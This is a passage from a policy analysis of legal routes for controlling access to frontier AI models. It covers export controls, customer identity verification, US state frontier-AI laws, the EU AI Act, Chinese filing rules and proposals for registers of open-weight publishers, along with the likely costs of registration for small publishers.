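Commerce could also have put frontier models on its published list of controlled items, as the Biden administration did with some model weights in January 2025. The Trump administration abandoned that rule, and BIS does not enforce it, though the text remains in the regulations. The Treasury's sanctions already cover some cloud services for Russia, but Harvard Law Review considers sanctions an even weaker legal basis, partly because the emergency-powers law behind them protects "informational materials". Export law also excludes published software.

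Legion, a US company that makes software for lawyers, challenged the order in federal court in Washington on June 23. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that the company called the loss of Fable 5 an "existential" harm. Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The court never ruled on that argument because Legion voluntarily dropped its claims, as Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7 in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The next company to receive such a letter will therefore have no ruling to rely on.

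### Remote access and cloud customers

Congress could give Commerce the power it may lack. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items that the export regulations already cover. Mayer Brown reported that the bill was still pending on June 30 and takes it as a sign that BIS needs new authority. The bill is only modest evidence of that, because legislators sometimes write a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. The 2009 and 2014 opinions, in which BIS itself described the limits, are stronger evidence.

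A remote-access control would in effect require identity checks, because a provider that needs a licence to serve foreign customers must first find out who its customers are. The burden would depend on how many models BIS covered. If it controlled only a few specialised cyber models, the rule would affect customers who already go through vetting, but controlling a general model like Fable 5 would mean that everybody, including Americans, had to provide evidence of citizenship or residence.

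In January 2024 Commerce also proposed an identity rule for companies that rent out computing capacity. They would have had to determine which customers were foreign, verify those customers' identities, and tell the department when one of them trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The draft relied on the president's emergency powers rather than export law. It covered machines on which customers run software of their choice, so it would have applied to renting servers to run a downloaded open-weight model, but probably not to a service that only answered prompts with the company's own model. The Biden administration left office a year later without making the rule final, so the draft is not binding.

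### A duty to verify every customer

New legislation could settle what the government may demand, but the government would still need a good reason to demand it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sets out eight premises behind a general duty to verify customers and argues that they fail for AI. The first is the freedom to do business without keeping records for the state. The next three are that some transactions carry a higher risk of crime, that other remedies are inadequate, and that knowing the customer makes timely enforcement possible. Providers must also be able to tell precisely when someone carries out a risky transaction, and must not collect needless information or misuse it. The last two are that detection leads to enforcement and that enforcement benefits the public.

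Cato tests the premises on a hypothetical law that would make AI laboratories monitor customers who do "cyber-related" work. A company that wants a business account would have to say how many users it will have, what share of them will do such work, and what the work involves. The laboratory would then keep the company's logs for at least 30 days.

Few people would dispute that those who want a verification duty should have to justify it. But using a hosted model already means giving up some privacy. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 before any law required it, and OpenAI keeps abuse logs for up to 30 days by default. A statute could set a common minimum, so that people turned away by one provider cannot simply move to a laxer one. It could also limit what providers collect, which customers cannot do themselves.

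Cato objects to singling out risky transactions because nobody can say where risky cyber work begins. Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses), vulnerability research and routine software patching could all count. A laboratory that faces penalties for missing a dangerous customer would report every doubtful one, and small firms might give up security work to avoid the attention. The objection is sound against a duty that depends on what customers type, but a duty that depends on which model they use has a clearer boundary. A provider knows which accounts can use a model like Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6-Cyber, which has reduced refusals.

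Someone still has to decide which models the rule covers. Hoefer distinguishes a rule that covers a model only if it adds to what adversaries can already do from one that covers any model with a sensitive capability. The second is easier to administer but could cover nearly every frontier model, which would bring back the general duty that Cato opposes.

Cato would rather try heavier penalties, better-funded investigators and stronger cybersecurity first, though it notes that nobody has tested these rigorously. The first two depend on catching the offender, and Cato warns that a US subpoena has little force in many of the countries where attackers live. An identity check has the advantage of coming before the harm. The June settlement offers a better alternative than any on Cato's list, because Anthropic's classifier stopped the disputed behaviour without identifying anyone. But the classifier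 also blocks harmless requests from honest programmers, and the case for verification is strongest where it lets a provider lift those blocks for people it knows.

Cato uses banking to argue that collecting names does not produce enforcement. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a US bank must report every cash transaction above $10,000, with the name and address of the person presenting the cash and the number of the document used to verify them. Even customers of several decades are not exempt. Congress ordered cuts to the reports in 1994, found in 2001 that their volume was again hindering law enforcement, and ordered another review in 2020. Cato says that in a single year the regime cost $59 billion in compliance and generated 28 million reports, but led to only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority.

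That is about 100,000 reports for each investigation. This ratio understates the system's value, since the FBI and other agencies also use bank reports, and a count of investigations leaves out the crimes that reporting deterred. Even so, defenders of the system would have to show that these uncounted benefits are very large to justify its cost.

The comparison is weaker for AI because the bank rules combine two duties that a law could separate. Banks must identify their customers and also send reports to the government, and the reports create the large volume of paperwork. A model provider could verify its customers, keep the records and disclose them only in response to a legal demand. It can also use what it learns to refuse a customer's next request without involving an investigator. Cato's figures are therefore a strong argument against automatic reporting but a much weaker one against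 verification.

Cato's best example shows why risky transactions are hard to spot. One user is testing the security of a rural hospital system on the hospital's behalf, and another belongs to a ransomware gang, which locks up victims' data and demands payment. Both type the same prompt, asking the model to map the services that a network exposes to the internet. The provider cannot tell them apart from the prompt, and asking what they are doing will not help, because the criminal will also claim to be a tester.

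The example is a stronger argument against filters than against identity checks. If the prompts are identical, a classifier must refuse both users or help both, and only information from outside the conversation can separate them. A name is not enough, but a letter from the hospital or proof that the user controls the network might be, since a criminal would find either much harder to produce than a false description. Requiring such evidence suits a provider with a few thousand security customers. It would be absurd for the millions of people who use a chatbot for recipes and emails, and a small tester with an informal agreement could struggle to supply the evidence.

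Cato also expects criminals to avoid the check. People evade bank reports by splitting their cash into deposits below $10,000, and they continued to do so after Congress made it a crime. AI users can spread work across accounts and providers more easily, as the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic traced to Chinese laboratories showed. They can also run an open-weight model themselves. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, offers a partial answer. Reddie treats user vetting as one of several layers, including monitoring and technical safeguards, that are meant to make misuse harder rather than eliminate it. On that view, a check that some criminals evade can still be worth having, but only if it places little burden on everyone else, and a universal check does not meet that condition.

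### What the check would reveal

Privacy is the objection that better technology is least likely to remove. The company in Cato's example would have to describe its security work, and the description might reveal its product plans or unfixed flaws in its clients' systems. A laboratory with thousands of such customers would hold records of who is probing which systems and where the weak points are, which a hacker or a dishonest employee could use to choose targets. Cato expects this risk to grow if regulators copy the Bank Secrecy Act, under which banks keep records for five years.

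Some of this is avoidable. A law could let providers collect descriptions of work only for the most dangerous capabilities, and could limit how long they keep them. An outside company can hold the identity documents, as Persona does for Anthropic, so that a thief who breaks into one system does not get both the names and the conversations. A provider could also confirm a single fact, such as a customer's age or residence, and then delete the evidence. The age checks on pornography sites that the Supreme Court upheld in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) require only one such fact.

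If nobody keeps the link between an account and a person, investigators cannot trace the person later, and tracing is one of the main reasons for collecting the name. Legislators who want both privacy and tracing have to accept that somebody will hold the link. A privacy rule that fully preserves tracing therefore leaves most of the danger in place, and the protection depends on who can demand the link and how well the holder guards it.

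Cato also predicts that people will ask fewer questions. Security researchers, academics and journalists often ask models how an attack works so that they can defend against it or write about it. If they know that a provider records these questions under their real names for possible government review, some will stop asking or move to foreign and open-weight models, where US laboratories can't see what they ask. Cato doesn't measure this effect, but it is plausible, and it would drive away careful and law-abiding users along with the others. Verifying only users who want reduced refusals would do less damage, because journalists could still ask the standard model ordinary questions without proving their identity.

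### Enforcement and early access

Cato doubts that much would happen even if a provider detected a crime, because the agencies are short of money and staff. They may leave difficult foreign cases alone and pursue startups, which find compliance harder than large companies do. This could protect the biggest laboratories from competition. A law could exempt small providers, but criminals would then know which providers to use. Exempting weaker models makes more sense, because the burden would then depend on what a customer could do with the model rather than on the provider's size.

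Providers can also enforce without the state, by closing an account in any country. This is faster than prosecution, but it gives companies considerable power over people who may have done nothing wrong. Reddie observes that controlling access makes firms gatekeepers whose commercial incentives may not match the public interest. Cato makes a related point about banks, which the Treasury can designate as agents of the government, and fears that AI laboratories would quietly acquire the same role. The best reply is that the laboratories already act as gatekeepers, with fewer obligations than a law would impose. A statute could require providers to give reasons for a refusal and allow an independent appeal, neither of which OpenAI's organisation check provides.

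The June order is the most direct evidence on whether enforcement serves the public. It cut off all users of Fable 5, including American companies, and disrupted the work of Legion's Canadian developers, whom nobody had accused of wrongdoing. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that it also showed foreign customers they could lose access to American AI overnight. They cite the Chinese company Z.ai, which released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised borderless access. The order could explain the advertising, but not the model itself, which Z.ai could not have built in a day. They also claim that the ban shut most engineers at US laboratories out of their own models, but they rely on figures for foreign-born staff, some of whom are citizens or permanent residents whom the order did not cover.

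Supporters of regulation need not defend any of this. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process with clear technical grounds, and Rozenshtein asks Congress for meaningful standards and a defined procedure. A verification duty written that way would avoid the arbitrariness of a private letter, but lawmakers would still have to show that identifying customers prevents enough harm to justify the burden.

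Cato accepts verification in one setting, when a laboratory gives a small group of partners early access to its most capable systems. Most of the premises behind verification hold there. The risk lies in access to the model itself, so nobody has to classify prompts. The partners are few, they can prove who they are, and they gain something in return. Verifying them is also less restrictive than withholding the model from everyone.

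The next dispute is over who chooses the partners. Lutnick approved the organisations that got Mythos 5 back in June and kept the right to change the list at any time. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small vetted group at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." A law limited to early access could require a laboratory to know who its partners are but let it choose them.

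## What existing and proposed laws require of those who publish weights

No federal law in the United States requires anyone to register before publishing weights, and the voluntary federal review reportedly does not cover American open-weight models. The existing duties come from three states, the European Union and China. Publishing weights does not by itself trigger any of them. They apply because of the computing power a developer used, its revenue or where it offers a model, and in most cases they are the same whether the developer publishes the weights or keeps them on its own servers.

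### New York, California and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a broadly capable model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations by computer chips), and a frontier developer is anyone who trains one. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard because developers of advanced models will operate in those states.

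The computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations is far out of reach for a small organisation. If a university had 1,000 AI chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, they would take about eight years to reach it.

Publishing weights counts as deploying a model. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill whose registration section is now in the state's code, defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This covers downloads as well as hosted access. California and Illinois use the same wording.

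Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a model. The report must include the developer's web address, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. A model card, the description that usually accompanies a release, is enough if it contains these items. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help from the model with weapons such as biological ones, a serious crime that the model commits without human supervision, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

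This duty is slightly weaker than a requirement to name the publisher. The developer needs a working website and contact address but does not have to give its legal name, so a pseudonymous laboratory could comply.

Another exception covers models that a developer shares mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate them. A company that puts an unnamed model on OpenRouter, as somebody did with Ox Alpha in August, might rely on it. Illinois extends the exception to research. An open download is harder to describe as a test or a research project, because anybody may take the weights for any purpose and the developer gets no results back.

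### Registration with a state

New York adds registration from January 1, 2027. Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives:

- the company's identity and every name under which it does business
- its principal address and its New York offices
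- three points of contact
- its owners, which for a private company means anyone who holds 5% or more, or did so in the past five years, and for a publicly traded one means holders of 50% or more

The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change materially or a model changes owner. The state publishes a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details.

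The section bans companies from operating without a filed statement, but unlike a licensing law, it gives New York no power to reject a complete statement or make a company wait for approval. The state in effect registers companies, not releases, so a company that has filed may publish as many models as it likes until its next renewal. The state decides what information the form must contain, so it could make filing more burdensome, but turning registration into a permit would probably require a new law.

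The register is already open, and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic must use its new online portal by January 1, The Paypers (2026) reports. It also reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that do not. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, runs the portal. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

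The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. A year's delay would cost $365,000 in daily penalties, less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of the smallest company on the register. The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and $3 million for later ones, from a large developer that fails to publish or transmit a required document. If a court counted the disclosure statement as such a document, a large developer that ignored the register could face these penalties too.

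The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* creates almost the same register from the same date, with yearly renewal. The state's emergency management agency keeps it. An earlier version of the bill sets the same penalty of $1,000 a day. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also pay for an independent audit every year. The audit checks whether they have followed the law's safety requirements, including their own safety plans. A release does not have to wait for the result, so the audit cannot stop publication.

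*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law reproduced by AGORA, an archive of AI laws, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, usually every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. It does not create a register. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois. These incidents include unauthorised access to weights that leads to death or injury.

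The state laws require a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk and weighs that risk in deciding whether to deploy a model. These frameworks, which companies write themselves, are the part of the laws most likely to stop a release of weights. New York and Illinois can fine a company that breaks its own framework. If a company promised in its framework never to publish the weights of a model that gives expert help with biological weapons, publishing them would be a violation. A competitor that had made no such promise could publish a similar model without breaking its framework.

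### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act starts from a much lower threshold. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The university with 1,000 chips would reach that number of operations in about three days.

The Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model, usually its developer, to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. It does not require the provider to register. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before putting a model on the market. The representative keeps the provider's contact details and documentation available to the authorities.

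Providers of open-source models do not need the representative or the documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify for this exemption, a provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and must not make money from the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Requiring payment for commercial use counts as making money, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The licence for Kimi K3 would probably fail the condition on making money because it requires larger sellers of access to have a separate agreement.

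A publisher can also lose the EU exemption by collecting personal data from downloaders, unless it does so strictly for security and without commercial gain. A laboratory that used Hugging Face's gate to collect email addresses for a marketing list would lose the exemption, but it could keep it if it used the gate only to block people it had banned. The exemption therefore gives publishers a small reason not to ask who is downloading their models.

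The duties increase for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes when training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The same university would need about nine and a half months to perform that many. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Finished weights can't be published until training ends, so the Commission should normally hear about a model before the public can download it. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The open-source exemption doesn't apply to these models, so a foreign developer needs an EU representative even if it gives the weights away.

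The provider must notify the Commission but does not need its consent to publish. The Commission can later ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall would not reach copies people had already downloaded.

These duties mostly don't apply to people who modify a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than one-third of the computing power that went into the original model. Even then, the modifier has to document only the modification. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold.

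Developers do not always disclose how much computing power they used, so the guidelines include substitute thresholds. According to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, a modifier then becomes a provider at one-third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and at one-third of 10²³ otherwise. For an ordinary model whose training took 10²⁴ operations, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²³ if the developer had published that figure, but about 3.3 × 10²² if it had not. Somebody with eight of the chips in the university example would reach the lower threshold in about four months, so a developer's secrecy can bring a small group under duties it would otherwise avoid.

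In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment delays the duties for many high-risk systems, bans more kinds of AI, allows more processing of personal data to detect bias, and expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act. None of these changes adds a duty for people who publish weights.

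### China's filing rules

China regulates AI services offered to the public more than the models behind them. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who uses the technology to offer content to the public in mainland China, but not to companies and research bodies that develop models without offering them to the public there. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, regulators test a chatbot's answers before it launches, so the filing works much like a licence.

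A laboratory that only uploads weights offers no such service and does not have to file, but a company that builds a public chatbot in China from those weights does. In a 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee told companies that build on somebody else's foundation model to choose one whose developer had already filed. A Chinese laboratory that wants domestic businesses to use its open-weight model therefore has a commercial reason to file, and the government will then know who it is and what it has built.

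### Proposals

The proposals differ most in whether they would let a government stop a release.

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a confidential government register. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the weights or the data. This would let the government learn who was building the most powerful models before deciding how to regulate them. Comparable registers already exist for companies, securities dealers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

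The proposal would make it illegal to deploy an unregistered model or use its services, and a developer that filed inadequate or deceptive information could lose its registration. The authority could therefore make a model unlawful for everyone, but only after finding fault with the filing. The developer of a hosted model could comply by shutting off access, but if the weights had been published, anyone who kept using their copy would be breaking the law.

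The threshold would also have become outdated. Hadfield and her co-authors wanted to set it near or slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Many open-weight models now exceed that level, including some small enough for universities and startups to produce, so if the threshold were never updated, the register would include many publishers it was not meant for.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-wrote, develops the idea into a detailed design. Developers would register a model before deployment and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would record the model's size, training data, computing power, security measures and test results, and whether it was open-source. The design has no licensing or mandatory standards, so a developer could register a model with poor test results and still publish it.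 The threshold for registration would be set above the models of 2024, and developers could group related models into families to avoid repeated paperwork.

To enforce registration, the design would require businesses and others that use frontier models to check that the models were registered, and would fine developers a percentage of their annual turnover for failing to register. Both measures work best against companies with customers, because an unpaid volunteer has no turnover to fine and somebody running a downloaded file at home is unlikely to check a government database.

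A Senate draft bill that Reuters described in September 2026 would give the government a stronger power, letting it block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the Reuters account. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The bill would also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would cover only the most advanced models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. The bill would override state AI laws, possibly including the registers in New York and Illinois.

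The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. A power to block differs from a licence because a release can go ahead unless the government acts. This difference may disappear for open weights, because the government would need notice of a release and enough time to test the model before the upload. A law that made the developer wait for the test would be close to requiring a licence to publish.

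Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further the same month with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason magazine, their bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Its restrictions would apply before publication, because a developer barred from building a model would have no weights to publish.

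### Five publishers

Five imaginary publishers show how the rules work. A large US laboratory has $5 billion in revenue, operates in all three states, and publishes a model whose training took 2 × 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese laboratory trained its model with as much computing power but has revenue of $300 million and no affiliates. A university group in New York publishes a model that took 10²⁴ operations under a free and open licence. A hobbyist compresses the Chinese model without further training and uploads the copy. Somebody using a pseudonym trains the Chinese model further, using 10²¹ operations, and publishes the result.

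The table assumes that people in all the relevant places can download every model. It covers only the legal duties each publisher would have for the release itself, except where it mentions a service.

| Rule | Large US laboratory | Chinese laboratory | University group | Hobbyist's compressed copy | Pseudonymous derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, from 2027 | Registration, framework, transparency report | Transparency report | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
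| California | Framework, transparency report | Transparency report | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Registration and transparency report, with framework and audit from 2028 | Transparency report | Nothing | Nothing | Arguably a transparency report |
| EU AI Act | Notification, risk duties, and a representative if it has no EU base | Notification, risk duties and a representative | Copyright policy and training summary, if the release is commercial | Nothing | Nothing |
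| China's filing rules | Nothing | Nothing, but filing for a public chatbot in China | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2023 registry proposal | Registration | Registration | Registration if the model exceeds the GPT-4 threshold | Unclear if the original is unregistered | Unclear |
| 2024 registry design | Registration before release | Registration before release | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Unclear |
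| Senate draft | Government could block release | Unclear | Probably nothing | Unclear | Unclear |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Pause, or a ban if the model has listed traits | Unclear | Probably nothing | Unclear | Unclear |

The EU Act covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, and excludes those developed and used solely for scientific research. A university group that publishes a model alongside a paper therefore has a good argument that it has no obligations under the Act, unless it publishes the model to attract customers for a spin-off company. New York's RAISE Act does not apply to the university, because its model falls well below the 10²⁶ computing threshold. The Act also exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state. The engrossed Illinois bill has no such exemption, so only the computing threshold would exclude a university's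 model there.

The table mostly supports the idea that Western rules identify large developers and leave individual uploaders alone. The hobbyist has no duties in any of the Western jurisdictions, because the duties fall on whoever trained the model and compressing it involves no training. The pseudonymous author would have needed about 67,000 times as much computing power to become a provider under the EU's one-third rule.

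A register of large developers will mainly help New York and Illinois learn who owns the private companies and which employee must answer the state's questions, since officials already know of companies such as OpenAI. A register that also covered smaller developers would reveal more, because officials are less likely to have heard of them.

The larger gap concerns the Chinese laboratory, which publishes a model built with as much computing power as the American one but has too little revenue to appear on either state register. It owes a transparency report in all three states, yet in New York and Illinois the penalties for failing to publish one apply only to large developers. If the laboratory belonged to Alibaba, whose revenue is far above $500 million, the same release would require registration. The states have in effect made registration depend on the revenue of a developer's corporate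 family, which is a poor measure of how dangerous its weights are.

A laboratory can also stay below 10²⁶ operations by training more efficiently, or by training on another model's answers, since the threshold doesn't count the computation used to train that other model. California's legislature foresaw part of this problem, and its findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. Among other things, it must consider whether outsiders could check which developers the law covers.

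Illinois's law may also unintentionally cover an individual. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. Illinois's definition instead refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications count the original training run as well as later changes. Read literally, this wording could make the pseudonymous author a frontier developer after a few days of work on eight chips, because the Chinese laboratory had already done the rest of the training. The author would then have to publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents, though the fines for failing to do either apply only to large developers. A court would probably prefer a narrower reading, since the law is plainly meant for companies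 that train frontier models from the start. The legislature could remove the doubt by copying California's wording.

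## What registration would cost open publishing

From January, New York and Illinois will register a small number of large companies, which leaves alone nearly everybody who uploads models to Hugging Face. A rule for anyone who publishes weights would reach far more people, and the usual objection is that it would damage open publishing. Step by step, the objection is this:

1. Much of the value of open weights comes from a large number of small publishers.
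2. Some of these publishers need to stay unnamed, or would rather.
3. A duty to register would stop some of them from publishing.
4. The loss would be greater than anything the register achieved.

There is good data on who publishes open models, but much less on why some publishers avoid using their legal names. None of the works below measures how many would stop publishing if they had to register.

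### Who publishes open models

*Economies of Open Intelligence* analyzes Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user, per model, per day. Of the 1.88 million models on the site, 851,000 had at least 200 downloads each, and together they had 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of the total. The other models, more than half of those on the site, had fewer than 200 downloads each.

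At the other end, the researchers took the 200 most-downloaded models of each week, a total of 2,875 models over the five years. These made up 0.15% of the models on the site but 49.6% of the downloads. Nearly all the other downloads were spread across about 848,000 models, which somewhat supports the idea that small publishers matter.

Small publishers have also moved into the top group. Companies' models accounted for 69% of the group's downloads up to 2022, but only 37% by 2025. The share from individuals with no organisation behind them rose from 17% to 39%. Volunteer communities went from nothing to about 10%, and universities and non-profits together stayed at roughly 15%. In the study's ranking of developers over the whole period, the accounts Bingsu (5.3% of downloads) and lllyasviel (4.7%) are just ahead of Facebook.

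These figures measure attention, which is only a rough guide to value. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running language models, automatically downloads a small, old model called OPT-125M whenever its developers run their tests, though hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. To reduce this distortion, the researchers based most of their rankings on downloads within a year of a model's creation.

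Much of the independent work is also repackaging, in which publishers compress a laboratory's weights or convert them to a format for a particular program. Three such publishers, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, had over 22% of the downloads of models created in the study's final year. "Community" publishing includes some businesses as well as hobbyists. For example, lmstudio-community carries the name of LM Studio, a software company that could easily register.

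Repackagers depend on the laboratories whose models they convert. When the researchers credited each download to the original model instead of the copy, developers outside the top 20 still had more than half of the downloads, up from about a fifth. That probably overstates their contribution, because uploaders who don't name the model they started from keep the credit. There are also signs that downloads are becoming concentrated again. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together had 14% of the downloads of recent models.

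The claim that small publishers supply much of the value is broadly right, but some are harder to replace than others. If someone who compresses popular language models stopped, another publisher would often have a version ready. The only maintainer of a speech model for a small language would be harder to replace. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market, and a model that lets East African farmers diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. These models are worth having even if few people download them.

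### How many publishers a rule would reach

The download study counts models rather than publishers, so the number of publishers is a guess. Accounts hold anywhere from one model to thousands, and the table assumes an average of two to ten per publisher.

| Who would have to register | Models covered | Publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who publishes on Hugging Face | 1.88 million | 188,000 to 940,000 |
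| Publishers of models with at least 200 downloads | 851,000 | 85,000 to 425,000 |
| Publishers of models that have been in a weekly top 200 | 2,875 | 290 to 1,440 |
| Developers of large open models only | A few dozen | 10 to 50 |

The last row is the roughest estimate because it rests on the cost of training at that scale and on Mozilla's August 2026 comparison of open models, which covered only sixteen notable releases. The other rows describe Hugging Face as of August 2025, so they leave out later uploads and every other platform. Even if these figures contain large errors, a rule for everyone would cover several hundred times as many publishers as a rule for the most popular models.

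The size of a register affects how it works as well as what it costs. If a clerk needed ten minutes to check each identity, an office with ten clerks, each working 1,800 hours a year, would take about two to nine years to check everyone on Hugging Face. Unless publishers could upload while they waited, registration would in practice become a licence, and some publishers would wait years for it.

A download threshold would keep the number of models to register manageable, but nobody knows on the day of release which models will be popular. The duty could only apply later, after thousands of people already had the files. Late registration would still help an authority trace a publisher, but it couldn't prevent anything. Popularity is also a poor sign of danger. Only about a fifth of the 2025 downloads in the study's top group were of models that generate text, and many of the rest were of models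 that sort text, recognise images or transcribe speech. Meta would have to register OPT-125M, an obsolete model, because vLLM's tests download it so often.

A registration rule that covered only models trained with very large amounts of computing power would avoid nearly all of this burden on small publishers, because hardly any individual could train such a model. The objection therefore applies mainly to a rule that covers everyone.

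### Who would rather not be named

An individual account on Hugging Face may use a person's full legal name, a nickname or a random string. *Economies of Open Intelligence* does not separate these, so the 39% share for individuals does not measure how many publishers are anonymous. The paper also does not assign individuals to countries, to protect their privacy.

*Policy or Community?* (Kang, Lin and Hwang, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build and release their own generative models. The creators wanted platforms to help them reduce harm from their models, recognise their contributions and originality, and protect their ownership. Creators who want credit have a reason to be identifiable, though a stable pseudonym is enough to receive it. Protecting ownership is harder under a pseudonym, because anyone who sues over a stolen model will usually have to reveal their identity.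 Nineteen interviews can't show how many creators would refuse to register.

Some people would be reluctant to register before publishing a model. An employee may publish in the evenings against an employer's wishes, a researcher may live under a government that dislikes what a model will discuss, and someone who makes adult art may not want colleagues to know. People who remove a model's refusals and publish the result are probably the most reluctant. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*, anyone can go to Hugging Face and download versions of leading Chinese models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the safeguards removed, and security researchers can use these versions to look for vulnerabilities. Someone who publishes one for that purpose may reasonably fear being blamed for what a stranger does with it.

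Registration creates a difficulty for both its supporters and its opponents. The publishers it is most likely to scare off include many that supporters most want to identify, and the form would not show which publishers are careful and which are reckless.

Mozilla's examples of open publishing offer little evidence about how registration would affect anonymous publishers. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes that "none of them asked permission". His examples include a broadcaster and a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers, and both already have public names and addresses. They would lose something if they had to wait for approval, but very little if they only had to file a form.

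### Whether registration would deter them

There is no direct evidence of how registration would affect open publishing. The download records cover years in which no country made individual publishers register. Kang and colleagues studied how creators respond to platforms' policies, not to a legal duty to give their names. The New York and Illinois registers cover only companies with large legal departments.

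The closest evidence is about people who download models rather than those who publish them. In the download study, models that require users to accept conditions or share their details first accounted for none of the downloads in the top group up to 2022 and 3.6% in 2025. These include Meta's popular Llama models, so many people will hand over some information to get a model they want. But downloaders get something in return immediately, while a hobbyist who gives a model away has no revenue to offset the paperwork, and a fine for filling in the form wrongly could cost more than the hobby is worth to them.

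Many publishers spend days on a model before uploading it, so a five-minute registration would hardly matter to them. The effect would also depend on whether the public could see their names, whether they could upload the same day, and whether registering exposed them to new lawsuits. A free form with a private entry might deter almost nobody, while a public register with personal liability could stop many people from publishing.

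A hosting platform could measure fairly cheaply how many new publishers an identity check would deter. It could ask a random sample of them to verify their identity before their first upload, then compare how many went ahead with how many did in a group that it didn't ask. This would measure the effect of the check itself, but not the effect of fearing a government register, which could well be larger.

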